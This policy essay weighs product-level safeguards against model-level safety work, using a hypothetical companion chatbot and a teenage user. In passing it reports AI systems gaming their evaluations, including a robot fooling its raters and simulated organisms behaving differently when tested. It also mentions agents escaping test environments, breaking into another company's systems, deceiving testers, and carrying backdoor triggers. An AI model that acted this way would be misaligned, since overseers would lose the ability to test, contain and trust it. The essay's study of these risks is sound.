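# Dividing AI Safety Effort Between Deployed Products and the Models Beneath Them

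## The two places safety effort can go

A chatbot often reaches the public through more than one company. The model developer trains a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many different products run. The product operator builds a service around a model, which may be its own or rented from another company. Safety here means the absence of harm to people or the environment from what a system does, the broad definition given in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025). A company or a government can pursue safety in the service, in the model, or in both.

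People disagree about how to split the effort. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, it makes no sense to ask whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which it is used, which favours putting effort into the product. Others would put most of the effort into the model, because every product built on it inherits its faults. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, takes a middle position, with some interventions at the model and others at the system or its setting. Tracing one conversation back to its beginnings makes it easier to see what each side is asking for.

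### A companion app, from training to bedtime

Suppose a small firm sells a companion chatbot called Wren, an app that simulates an ongoing friendship with its user. The firm sends users' messages through an API, a connection between two companies' software, to a model that a much larger company trained, and passes back the replies. One user, who talks to Wren most nights, is fifteen but gave her age as nineteen when she signed up.

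The earliest chance to protect her came long before she signed up, when the developer chose the model's training text. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company filtered harmful content, above all hazardous knowledge about biology, from the training text of two open-weight models. These are models whose trained parameters are published so that anyone can run or alter them. In Wren's case, a developer might drop forums that encourage self-starvation. Nobody at Wren has a say in this choice, and the firm may not exist yet when it is made. Filtering is also imprecise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report from an industry body of large AI developers, notes that much knowledge is both useful and dangerous, and that a model can assemble a dangerous ability from harmless-looking material.

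Behavioural training comes next. People write example answers for the system to imitate, or compare pairs of answers so that training rewards the better one, or have another AI system grade answers against written principles. At this stage the developer can teach the model to refuse requests for methods of self-harm and train it against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Sycophancy matters much more in a companion than in a spreadsheet tool. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful examples in later training are sometimes enough to undo this training, and developers who train too hard for caution get models that refuse ordinary medical questions.

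Then the developer tests the model and decides whether to release it. OpenAI tested the larger gpt-oss model against its own danger thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. To simulate an attacker, its staff also retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in the first two areas. The retrained version still fell short of the thresholds, and OpenAI released the original model. Refusing release is the strongest safety measure a developer has, because it stops every product that would use the model. For an open-weight model it is also nearly the last, because the developer can't add safeguards or withdraw the model after release.

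Those thresholds have little to do with a teenager's sixth month of nightly conversation. Safety engineers outside AI would find that odd. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) consider the same humanoid robot in two workplaces. In a care home, the main worry is how hard it presses against a frail person, while in a factory it is whether maintenance staff can switch off its autonomy before they come near. They call assessment in the place of use "downstream" safety and the testing of general capabilities "upstream" safety. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes what this means in practice for companies like these two. Developers know how their models fail but not how people will use them, and deployers, often smaller and less technical, adapt the models in the places where harm occurs, so no single company sees the whole chain.

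Wren's staff now write the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, telling it to be affectionate, remember the user's day and stay in character. How much such instructions can do depends on the model's developer. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that under the Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave, OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the business building on the model, then the user's. A business may change defaults such as tone, but it may not override hard rules, such as those on direct physical harm. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec intends. Wren can also use its instructions to make the product safer, for example by telling the model to drop the character whenever a user mentions suicide. If Wren had chosen an open-weight model, it could also fine-tune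 it, which means training it further for Wren's narrower purpose.

Age assurance means any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. Wren asked the girl how old she was, and it has the wrong age on file. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced the early rollout of a ChatGPT system that predicts whether an account belongs to a minor, uses the under-18 experience when it is unsure, and gives adults a way to prove their age. The app has to supply this kind of signal, because the model receives only the text of a conversation and whatever the operator adds to it. Even the best under-18 training does little for a girl whose account lists her as nineteen, unless she mentions something that suggests her real age, such as her maths homework.

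The app can also add up a user's time over a week, suggest a break (as ChatGPT does in long sessions), close at midnight for minors, or give a parent control of the settings.

Tonight she writes that she does not want to wake up tomorrow. A separate software filter can score that message before the model receives it, and another can score the reply before she reads it. Some filters are language models that follow a written policy, and others are smaller models that a company has trained for this one job. A probe is a kind of filter that takes less compute and reads the activations inside the main model as it runs. Whoever runs the model can use probes, but Wren cannot, because the API returns only text.

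Account monitoring can pick up patterns across messages, such as a user writing later and later at night or returning to the same subject. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that someone judging an account with hundreds of queries has far more to go on than a system judging each query alone. They were writing about misuse, but the point also applies to distress. Wren keeps the account and its history, whereas the developer may see only a stream of requests from Wren, with no sign of which ones came from the same girl.

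The last safeguard is crisis referral. The app can show her a local helpline, as ChatGPT does through a partner organisation. The model can also urge her to call someone, as OpenAI asks its models to do when a teenager is in imminent danger. The app company and the model developer can both do this job, but they can get in each other's way if Wren's instructions say never to break character.

### Three kinds of measure, and one that moves about

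All of this sorts into three kinds of measure, according to what each one acts on.

| Kind of measure | What it acts on | In Wren's case | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-level work | The model itself | Training data, behavioural training, testing, the decision to release | The model developer, or an operator able to fine-tune |
| Filters and monitoring | Messages and accounts around an unchanged model | Scoring her message and the reply, watching the account over weeks | Either company |
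| Interaction controls | How a person uses the service | Age checks, time limits, reminders, parental settings, crisis protocols | The product operator |

Product-level measures are those in the last two rows, applied where people use the service. Wren's standing instructions are harder to classify. They belong with the product, since the operator writes them and can change them overnight, but their effectiveness depends on how well the model was trained to follow them.

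Most of the confusion comes from the middle row. McDermid and colleagues count input filters as upstream controls because model developers introduce them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat monitoring queries as a different and much easier job than building safety into a model, even when the company hosting the model does the monitoring. Suppose a company that trains its own model and sells its own chatbot has twenty people on safety: ten on training and testing, six on filters, and four on age checks and time limits. Sixteen of them work upstream by the first way of counting, but only ten work on the model by the second. Two people could therefore cite different figures while approving of the same staffing.

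Filters can come from the model's developer or from the firm that builds on the model. Most closed models that companies serve over an API have some built in, as François and colleagues note, while a firm that builds on an open model has to assemble its own. The two can also share the work. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) came with a set of written policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model that only classifies content. One policy covers romantic or violent role-play, which is close to Wren's main business. If Wren downloads the classifier and the policy, OpenAI will have trained the filter and drafted its rules, and Wren will run it, adjust it and decide what happens when it flags a message. OpenAI calls the policies a starting point and leaves the rest to the firms that know their own products.

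Safety measures are better classified by what they change than by who owns them. A filter acts while someone is using the service and leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it is a product-level measure no matter who pays for it. If Wren, a product operator, fine-tuned a model, that would be model-level work.

### Who spends, and who answers for it

"Where should safety effort go?" can mean how a company should divide its staff and computing power among the rows of that table, or which company the law should make responsible. Answering one question doesn't settle the other. If a law bound only Wren, Wren might comply by paying the developer for a better-behaved model. If it bound only the developer, the developer might leave training as it was and tighten the filters on its API.

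*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) sets out the legal choices in a mathematical model with two firms, a creator of general-purpose technology and a specialist that adapts it to a particular domain. The regulator can impose a safety floor, or minimum level of safety, on the creator, the specialist, both or neither. The firms bargain in advance over how to share the revenue, and the creator invests first, so a floor for one firm can change how much the other spends.

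Existing principles for choosing among those options only partly settle the question. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) gives each task to whichever party has the information, capability or opportunity to act on it. That works for probes and parental settings, but it helps less with her message at twenty past eleven, because both companies could have caught it. Real chains can also include more than two parties. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes three roles under the EU's AI Act: the model's provider, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer who uses that system. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) adds data suppliers, hosting services and firms that adapt models for others, with boundaries between roles blurry enough to raise the cost of oversight.

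Sometimes one company fills both roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT, which it calls a "first-party" deployment. In December 2025 it added principles for under-18 users to the Model Spec while it was extending parental controls and starting on age prediction in the app. For such a company, it matters much less which role carries a legal duty, since the same firm is responsible either way. The company still has to decide how to divide its safety spending between the model and the product.

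OpenAI is further removed from its users in other parts of its business. It sells models over an API, with some protections around them, to operators like Wren. It has also given away the gpt-oss models, warning that some firms using them will have to add their own safeguards to match those it puts around its API and products.

### What "necessary but not sufficient" means

The claim to test is that product-level measures are necessary but not sufficient. Almost nobody would deny this when it is stated loosely, so it needs exact terms. Let P be the set of harms that the best achievable product-level measures would stop, and M the set that the best achievable model-level work would stop.

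"Necessary" means that at least one harm lies in P and outside M, so only product measures can stop it. A likely candidate is the number of hours she spends on Wren, which no single reply causes. "Not sufficient" means that at least one harm lies outside P and remains however good the product measures are. Candidates are the harm a person does with a downloaded model and no app, and anything that goes wrong while a developer is still using a model internally.

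Measures seldom stop a harm outright, so "stop" has to mean reducing it to a level that someone is prepared to accept, and people will disagree about that level. The definitions still rule out some common inferences. A study showing that teenagers ignore break reminders does not prove insufficiency, because P includes filters, and a good filter might still have caught the harm. Insufficiency also does not imply that the money should go to the model, because a harm can lie outside both P and M. To draw that conclusion, one has to find harms that are in M but not in P.

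A single example is also enough to establish each half of the claim. A company that spends 95% of its safety budget on the product and one that spends 5% could both accept the claim, so it does not by itself determine the proportions. Both halves concern the best achievable measures. Wren's sign-up page accepted a fifteen-year-old's word about her age, which is a reason to get a better age check, but it would count towards insufficiency only if no achievable check, filter or limit could have protected her.

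## The case for safeguards on products and uses

People who would put most safety effort into products, and into the places where AI output ends up, first argue that whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside the conversation. A developer cannot train a model to act on information it never receives.

### The phishing email

*AI safety is not a model property*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, gives the standard example of a phishing email, which persuades its reader to open a link or attachment that steals passwords or installs malicious software. A typical one warns of an urgent project deadline and asks the reader to click a link. A manager chasing a late report could send the same words. The linked page makes the email malicious, and whoever requests the email has no reason to show the model that page.

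Better training cannot help a model tell a marketer from a thief when both send the same request, because its decision to refuse can depend only on the request it receives. Training can change how often the model refuses, but any rule that turns away the thief nine times in ten also turns away the marketer nine times in ten. If one such request in a thousand comes from a thief, the developer refuses 999 honest requests for every dishonest one. Jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model out of its safety training, are a different problem. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers may be able to fix them, but that would not stop the thief, who can get the email without one.

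They find the same pattern elsewhere. A propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading frame himself. This method is also more effective, according to research they cite, in which true but misleading material increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false material did. A model asked for an essay lacks the information to determine whether it is doing someone's homework. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* adds the example of a spammer whose request for a product review looks just like a real customer's.

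Their biological example is weaker. They argue that most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask concerns ordinary laboratory work, so a developer would have to refuse all bioengineering questions to be sure of giving no help. But a developer need not aim for certainty, and could refuse only the narrow questions that rarely have an innocent purpose, such as how to make a pathogen spread more easily, while still answering nearly all legitimate biology questions.

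### Defences at the point of attack

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that "defenses against misuse must primarily be located outside models". For phishing, they suggest email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses. In their longer 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they add browser warnings, operating-system protections and staff training. For biological weapons, they would screen purchases of the materials.

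They would also change red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. They want testers to find out what attackers will soon be able to do, so that defenders have time to prepare. They consider it pointless to ask whether someone can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. In their view, outsiders should lead the work, because a developer that turns its own model into a powerful hacking system learns only that it is about to release something it cannot make safe.

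Almost none of this work falls to a chatbot company. The recipient's mail provider runs the scanner, and a laboratory supplier checks the order. A filter on the chatbot's replies would have no more information than the model, because it would process the same innocent email. Phishing, the essay's best-known example, is a good reason not to rely on the model, but it lies largely outside both P and M, so it leaves Wren's staff with very little to do.

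Account monitoring is the main exception. After an attack, a company that hosts a closed model can compare it with an account's earlier queries and find evidence of intent that nobody had when the queries arrived. The threat of suspension or prosecution may also deter people. Narayanan and Kapoor want anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse, though they admitted in 2024 that developers had published too little to show how well monitoring worked.

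They also accept that some safeguards belong in the model. Child sexual abuse material is harmful however it is used, so developers should train models to refuse to produce it, and they put memorised copyrighted text in the same class. They originally included intimate images of people who had not consented, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the subject agreed. They still think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is worthwhile. The correction reveals a second condition in their argument. A model's lack of context matters only when refusing everyone would sacrifice a lot, and a ban on generating nudes sacrifices far less than a ban on writing emails.

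Narayanan and Kapoor say that moving defences downstream places a great burden on the rest of society. For instance, nobody can now treat a realistic video as proof of anything. They think developers should bear part of that burden, since they take the profits, but that the law has no tool to make them.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

Their position is largely the same, but its emphasis has changed. In 2025 they said that refusal training is inherently brittle and that this is unlikely to be fixable. They also restated the phishing case as a chain of steps: scanning social media, choosing targets, writing messages, then using stolen passwords to enter accounts. They argue that each step is harmless alone and that the harm comes from combining them, which happens only in the attacker's code. This is a stretch for the last step, since a request to log in with stolen passwords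 looks bad by itself. They also said they were not against alignment, the training that makes a model behave as its developer intends. They credited it with reducing harmful and biased outputs, making commercial chatbots possible and making misuse somewhat harder for casual wrongdoers.

The same essay extends the argument from misuse to models that act against their developers' intentions. It again places the primary defence downstream of the model, in hardened infrastructure and human control over important decisions. But it treats deception by a model as an engineering problem for developers to handle during both development and deployment, which leaves them much work to do on the model itself.

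By May 2026 the contrast was between resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, and nonproliferation, keeping powerful models out of most people's hands. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so a government enforcing nonproliferation would have to keep extending its control over what people may publish. They would rather fund security testing at schools, hospitals and power grids. As a precedent, they cite the automated tools that have found software flaws at superhuman scale for years. Anyone can download these tools, but they ended up mainly in the hands of defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim the transition was painless, and they accept that restricting access to a new model might help in the short run by giving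 defenders a head start.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) calls for a broad portfolio of defences "of which alignment is only one part", with resilience at the centre. *At a glance*, the index of their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, still lists the 2024 essay as foundational. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk published in the newsletter, Narayanan says the wider framework holds unless some discontinuity arrives, such as AI systems that improve themselves.

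### Regulating use instead of development

Others conclude from the point about context that governments should regulate what people do with AI, not how developers build models. The venture capital firm a16z, in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but does not dictate how manufacturers make hammers. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted in Willison (2024), argues that nobody who makes a general-purpose tool can guarantee its harmless use, so holding makers liable would leave the field to big companies with well-funded lawyers. He would regulate high-risk applications such as health care and criminal justice. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* points out that some existing law already applies to uses of AI. For example, HIPAA, the American health-privacy statute, governs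 how AI tools handle patient data, although Congress passed it long before hospitals had such tools.

In *Regulate Systems, Not Models*, Riggle makes the technical argument that a model is a file on a disk and can do nothing until someone loads it into a program and connects that program to the world. He was objecting to a 2024 California bill that singled out models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.

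The comparison of AI to a hammer fits fraud better than companionship. The state can prosecute a fraudster whether or not he used AI. When a fifteen-year-old talks to a companion chatbot like Wren until one in the morning, the person using the tool is also the person it may hurt, so a regulator of uses has to go after the company that sells the conversation. A rule on use can also reach further than its advocates suggest, because it can bind every clinic, lender and employer that adopts a chatbot, while a rule on frontier training binds a handful of firms. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* draws attention to the objection that rules on use often end up with a far broader scope.

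Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, explains why a government might manage one kind of rule and fail at the other. Koonin, a former US energy official now at the Hoover Institution, considers rules on domestic uses such as hiring, lending and diagnosis feasible and already under way. He sees three obstacles to rules on the development of ever more capable models:

- Inspectors cannot verify compliance. Uranium enrichment needs large plants that satellites can spot, and even biological weapons leave traces such as orders for DNA. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks the same from outside as forecasting the weather.
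- Countries would cheat, because AI brings military as well as economic advantage and the cost of restraint falls hardest on those who comply.
- Voters would not put up with it for long. Giving up AI development means giving up better cancer diagnosis and faster drug discovery, whereas few people miss a nuclear weapon their country never built.

The first obstacle shrinks as models grow, because the largest training runs need chips in quantities that are hard to get. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* predicts that Chinese laboratories will take longer than usual to match Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, partly because they have fewer chips. All three are obstacles to restraining AI worldwide, and Koonin still wants American laboratories to document their models' capabilities, red-team findings, safety tests and incidents for a government body. He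 also sees merit in letting officials demand fixes early. Those are duties on developers, so his paper does not support regulating use alone.

Koonin also warns that a laboratory that found supervision intolerable could move abroad or publish its model. An episode in June 2026 counts somewhat against that claim. The US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recounts that Anthropic complied and the government lifted the restriction within weeks. According to Mint, the order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic could obey it only by cutting off all users, and the ban ended after the company changed the protections on Fable, its guarded version of Mythos. A government can evidently compel a developer to act, and probably faster than it can inspect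 every business that uses AI.

It cannot contain the capability for long. Mint puts China's best models, most of them open-weight, only months behind America's and calls a permanent block unworkable. The ease of copying therefore supports use-based rules for harms that a slightly older model can cause. It has less bearing on whether to test the newest model before anyone has copied it. Enforcing rules against products also has problems, since in Laufer and colleagues' model a rule on the product firm alone can backfire.

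The First Amendment provides another argument against regulating models, because it limits the US government's power to restrict expression, and publishing software can count as expression. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the government once put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some, before court rulings and executive decisions undid the restrictions. The civil-liberties group CDT (2024) told a federal agency that the First Amendment may require the government to tailor its rules on open models.

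The First Amendment also gets in the way of rules on use. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for the Institute for Law & AI, note that many measures against AI misinformation face First Amendment hurdles. A rule about what Wren's character may say to an adult could meet the same objection, because Wren sells only conversation. But free-speech advocates do not oppose every rule on developers. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University urged a federal appeals court to reject xAI's attempt to block a California law on disclosing training data, according to the institute's *Artificial Intelligence* page. The free-speech argument is strongest against bans on publishing model weights and much weaker against a duty to disclose.

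Some sceptics of model rules don't favour use rules either. A 2025 proposal from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argues that both kinds of rule may miss the most distinctive risks of frontier development. It would regulate large developers as companies, much as American law regulates insurers. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as opposing only aggressive frontier-safety laws, such as the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, and not laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

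### Starting from the harm

Some who share the doubts about models want more regulation. Another Knight Institute essay, on how governments manage AI risk, argues for starting with the harm and working back to every point where someone could interrupt it. It criticizes the habit of starting with a component, usually the model, and tracing how each of its hazards might hurt someone. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The levee failure led to a $14.5 billion flood-control system, but weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths.

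In Wren's case, working back from the harm would draw attention to the age check, the late hours, and whether anyone answers the helpline at twenty past eleven. The essay proposes that companies assess each use of AI in its setting, as US federal agencies must under guidance that the Biden administration issued and the Trump administration reissued. It also calls for involving independent experts, arguing that firms lack the independence to police themselves. Its position therefore differs greatly from a16z's, although both would shift attention away from the model. The essay calls Narayanan and Kapoor's critiques compelling but doesn't claim to settle the dispute, and it still lists training data and models among the places to intervene.

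Curl and Rozenshtein offer a similar rule, that policy works better the more precisely it identifies the harm and the party best placed to prevent it. Following that rule does not always mean regulating the product. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?* opens a harm-centred proposal with two cases from 2026. In January, Google and the chatbot company Character.ai agreed to settle a lawsuit over the suicide of a 14-year-old who had heavily used a role-playing chatbot. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during internal tests. A consumer product regulator could have acted on the first case but done very little about the second.

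### Which harms the context argument covers

The argument about context depends on where the deciding fact is and who controls it, and both vary widely from one harm to another.

| Harm | What decides whether the output is harmful | Where that fact is | Does the argument hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, fake reviews, slanted use of true news | What the user will do with the text | With a user who hides it | Yes |
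| Child sexual abuse material, memorised copyrighted text | The content itself | In the output | No |
| Sexual images of a real person without consent | Whether the person agreed | Outside the conversation | Yes, but refusing everyone costs little |
| A bad reply to a teenager who says she does not want to wake up | What she has just written | In the conversation | No |
| Too many hours with a companion | Weeks of use | In the account record | Yes, unless the operator passes the record to the model |

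The fourth row matters most for companion chatbots. The 2024 essay is about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that its argument applies less strongly to failures such as bias and accidents. They set aside the problem of people relying on flawed legal or medical advice, but say that studying models makes sense there. The girl who writes to Wren at night hides only her age, and citing the essay against training a model to answer her well takes its argument too far. *AI safety is sometimes a model property* was right to object to blanket statements that exclude either level.

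The premise has also changed over time, because assistants now remember earlier conversations, read their users' files and open web pages. A model that can follow the link can see a fake login screen. If the thief asks an AI agent to run the whole attack, the model also processes the plan, which used to be in his own code. *AI as Normal Technology* already addresses broader access of this kind. It accepts that a model with extensive access to personal information could judge intent better, but argues that such access would break the security principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system gets only the access its job requires, and would create new openings for data theft. Those added risks are smaller when a user has already given an assistant access to her inbox for other reasons.

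Their older point, that the attacker chooses what the model sees, has held up better. He can request the email in one session, build the page in another and never mention the connection. More context therefore helps most with honest users. It helps with dishonest users only to the extent that they want the model to do the whole job, though splitting up the work means losing some of the automation that attracted them.

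More context can also do harm. The Knight Institute essay on risk management reports that long conversations weaken the effect of safety training. Six months of chat might give Wren's model evidence that the girl is getting worse, but also make it less likely to respond properly. A separate filter that scores each message on its own avoids this problem but can't take earlier messages into account.

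Tools also make it harder to test a model before release. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that no regulator can check a system against every task, setting and tool, especially tools that do not exist yet. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use, similar to the rules for driving and medicine. Tools may give a model more information about what its user is doing, but they also make its certificate a less reliable guide to how it will behave. If Wren let its companion buy things next spring, this year's test of the underlying model would not have covered how it behaves with a lonely teenager and a shopping tool.

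## The case for safety work on models and their developers

Wren is one of many firms that rent the same model. Others use it for tutoring, legal drafting and customer service, and a fault in the model affects all of them. People who would put most safety effort into models, or into the companies that make them, begin their case with this shared dependence.

### One fault, many products

Suppose a model learned in training to agree, late in long conversations, with users who call themselves a burden to their families, and 2,000 firms have built products on it. The developer could correct the training once. If the firms have to fix the problem themselves, and nine in ten notice it and add a filter that catches it, 1,800 firms will each pay for much the same repair and 200 products will still have the fault.

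Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, applies this reasoning to British policy. He writes that a government that wants models to resist jailbreaks can require this once, from the companies with the expertise to do it, or "thousands of times", from intermediaries without that expertise. He compares this to road safety, where the state regulates how people drive but also requires every car to have seatbelts.

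Operators may also be unable to find a fault in the model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, the Carnegie proposal for regulating developers as companies, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out that training can leave a model with a tendency to deceive, which its users have little ability to detect. They add that rules on use make little sense when the danger is that a system will blackmail or defraud its own user. An attacker who slips malicious text into the training data, so that a particular event later triggers bad behaviour, compromises every product built on the model at once.

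A fault can also pass to later models. A developer might use a model with hidden aims to train its successor or monitor the company's security. The damage would then spread to systems the original model never ran in, and no product operator could interrupt it.

Ritchie goes further and says that only developers can mitigate some harms. His list includes models that start sexual conversations with children, help people hack banks or make biological weapons, or escape human control. But Wren could catch a sexual reply to a child with an ordinary filter, so that harm lies in both P and M, and the reason to give it to the developer is cost and competence. The claim fits escape from human control much better, because a model could escape before any operator had the chance to install a filter.

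Good behaviour also carries over from a model to the products built on it less reliably than the argument suggests, because fine-tuning can undo it. Even when the developer fixes a problem in the model, some of the work remains. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document training and testing and to inform the firms that adapt their models. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that this information will not cover how one model creates different risks for a bank in Frankfurt and a bank in London. The developer should correct a bias in the training data, but each bank still has to find out what remains of it in its own lending decisions.

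### Harm before there is a product

Under product-safety rules for cars and medicines, a company builds a product, someone evaluates it, and it either goes back for more work or goes on sale. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts, argues that this process rests on two assumptions that fail for advanced AI: that harm comes mostly after release, and that an evaluator can tell whether the finished system is safe. A faulty brake line poses little danger to the public until the car is on the road, but an AI system with internet access could copy itself elsewhere or manipulate its testers before release.

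His evidence against the second assumption comes from small experiments. In one, people rated a simulated robot's attempts to grasp an object, and the robot learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to succeed. In another, the researcher Charles Ofria tried to stop simulated organisms from evolving faster reproduction by pausing the simulation at every mutation, measuring the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and deleting any mutant that reproduced faster. The rates stayed level for a while and then rose, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment's inputs and stop reproducing when they received them.

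Those organisms need not have planned anything. Selection favoured whatever passed the test, and an organism could pass without having the property that Ofria cared about. Training a chatbot to do well on safety tests could go wrong in the same way, though these examples don't show how often it does.

In 2023 there was less evidence that models could cause harm before release. Korzekwa supported the claim with a game-playing program that exploited a glitch to raise its score and with the Morris worm, a self-spreading program from 1988. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face during internal tests, and British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee have cited agents that escaped test environments as a reason for legislation. Their report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists weak controls on training, internal use and containment among ten gaps in British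 safeguards. The MPs want a regulator that can pause high-risk training and testing, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Wren could not provide the missing protection by changing its app.

Korzekwa's point about testing is also a problem for his own side, because if testing cannot show that a finished model is safe, a law that requires tests before release cannot guarantee safety. Tests are worth running because they can reveal faults, but a clean result is weak evidence that no fault exists. The problem may also be getting worse. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits of frontier developers, as saying that more powerful models are harder to oversee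 and that "it's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing".

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this. "There is no such thing as a safe model per se," they write, and they think it is often unhelpful to call safety a model property at all. Narayanan and Kapoor hold a similar view, but Ball and Ramakrishnan draw a different lesson from it. They argue that the law should supervise the largest developers, because those developers will probably control the most widely used AI systems. Weak tests are then a reason to inspect how a company trains, contains and monitors its models, as well as how the models score. Wren's staff would be in no better position to run the tests, since they have much less access to the same model.

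Korzekwa still thinks a comprehensive regime could well include product rules, especially early on. He declines to propose an alternative because he isn't sure which approaches are viable.

### The tutor and the accomplice

Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, objects to product regulation for a different reason. A model that can patiently explain chemistry to a child can do the same for a criminal, and a developer cannot easily remove one ability without the other, because both draw on general knowledge and skill at teaching. Any sensible policy therefore has to weigh the gains against the harms. He argues that product regulation provides no way to do this, since a court hearing a claim about one injury does not consider the people the system has helped.

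He expects the problem to grow as more regulators become involved. Consumer agencies will want fewer scams, biosecurity officials will want less help with pathogens, and unions will want to protect jobs. Each demand is reasonable on its own. But if ten agencies each imposed a restriction that removed 5% of the remaining useful answers, the model would lose about 40% of its useful answers without anyone having decided that the total loss was worthwhile.

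This reasoning is strongest for general assistants and for models that developers rent out for any purpose, and much weaker for narrow products. A tutoring company can restrict its app to the school syllabus and leave the model's other abilities intact for everyone else, and Wren can refuse to discuss chemistry without depriving anyone of a tutor. A rule that applies only to the app often avoids the trade-off that Leicht describes, but the trade-off returns when many product rules together push the developer to change the model itself.

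He has two further complaints. Liability law depends on dividing blame between a tool's maker and its user, which is difficult when AI agents act on vague instructions or for many people at once. Some harms also build up across products. If smartphones did damage teenagers' mental health, he argues, nobody could have found this by assessing the first iPhone or any single social media app, because the damage would have come from the combined spread of all of them. He expects the same of AI companions and therapists.

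The smartphone example also counts against model rules. Testing Wren's model before release would not reveal what happens when half the students in a school year talk to companions every night. Leicht favours rules on "inputs" instead of product rules. He includes among these transparency duties on developers, regulation of the companies themselves, private oversight bodies and control over who gets computing power. Little on that list would measure a slow change in teenagers' friendships, which would require studying the teenagers themselves.

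He acknowledges that his approach means accepting "some preventable near-future harms", including scams and lost jobs. He argues that political capital is limited, so a campaign for product rules uses up support that better rules need. That may be true of a single bill in a divided legislature, but it is a poor reason for Wren to go without an age check, which would use up no support in Congress if the firm added it voluntarily.

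### Ritchie's proposal for Britain

Britain mostly regulates AI where people use it, through each sector's existing regulators. Ritchie, who co-wrote a book chapter on British AI regulation, would keep that system and add requirements for the most powerful models. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of those models. Most frontier companies have already agreed, under the voluntary Seoul principles, to identify and manage risks, test models before release and tell governments how they did so. Ritchie wants a new regulator to enforce those commitments.

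The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and advises ministers. Ritchie argues that this is not enough, comparing AISI to a fire alarm in a country that still lacks sprinklers and fire exits. He points out that AISI cannot make a company hand over a model or act on its findings.

He gives more weight to the worry that companies would stop confiding in AISI if their disclosures could reach a regulator. He would keep the regulator separate from AISI and limit what information passes between them, as Britain already does in financial services. He also expects voluntary cooperation to weaken as models become more dangerous, because a company that does nothing after AISI warns it of a risk may face a negligence claim.

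A harder objection is that banning an American model in Britain would not keep out a virus designed with it. Britain would suffer the attack without the best tool for finding a cure. Ritchie sees some merit in this, but thinks the model would help little against threats where attack is much easier than defence. Other harms, such as a chatbot's sexual conversations with a child, do not cross borders. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, also recommends tailored rules for frontier systems alongside rules on uses, but warns that overly strict British rules could deny people the technology without much reducing global risk.

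Ritchie's argument about sovereignty is less convincing. Britain had no say when the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable model in June 2026, and he counts this as a reason to have a British regulator. Such a regulator might have improved Britain's bargaining position, as he hopes, but its power to block models from the British market could not have kept Fable available once Washington wanted it withdrawn.

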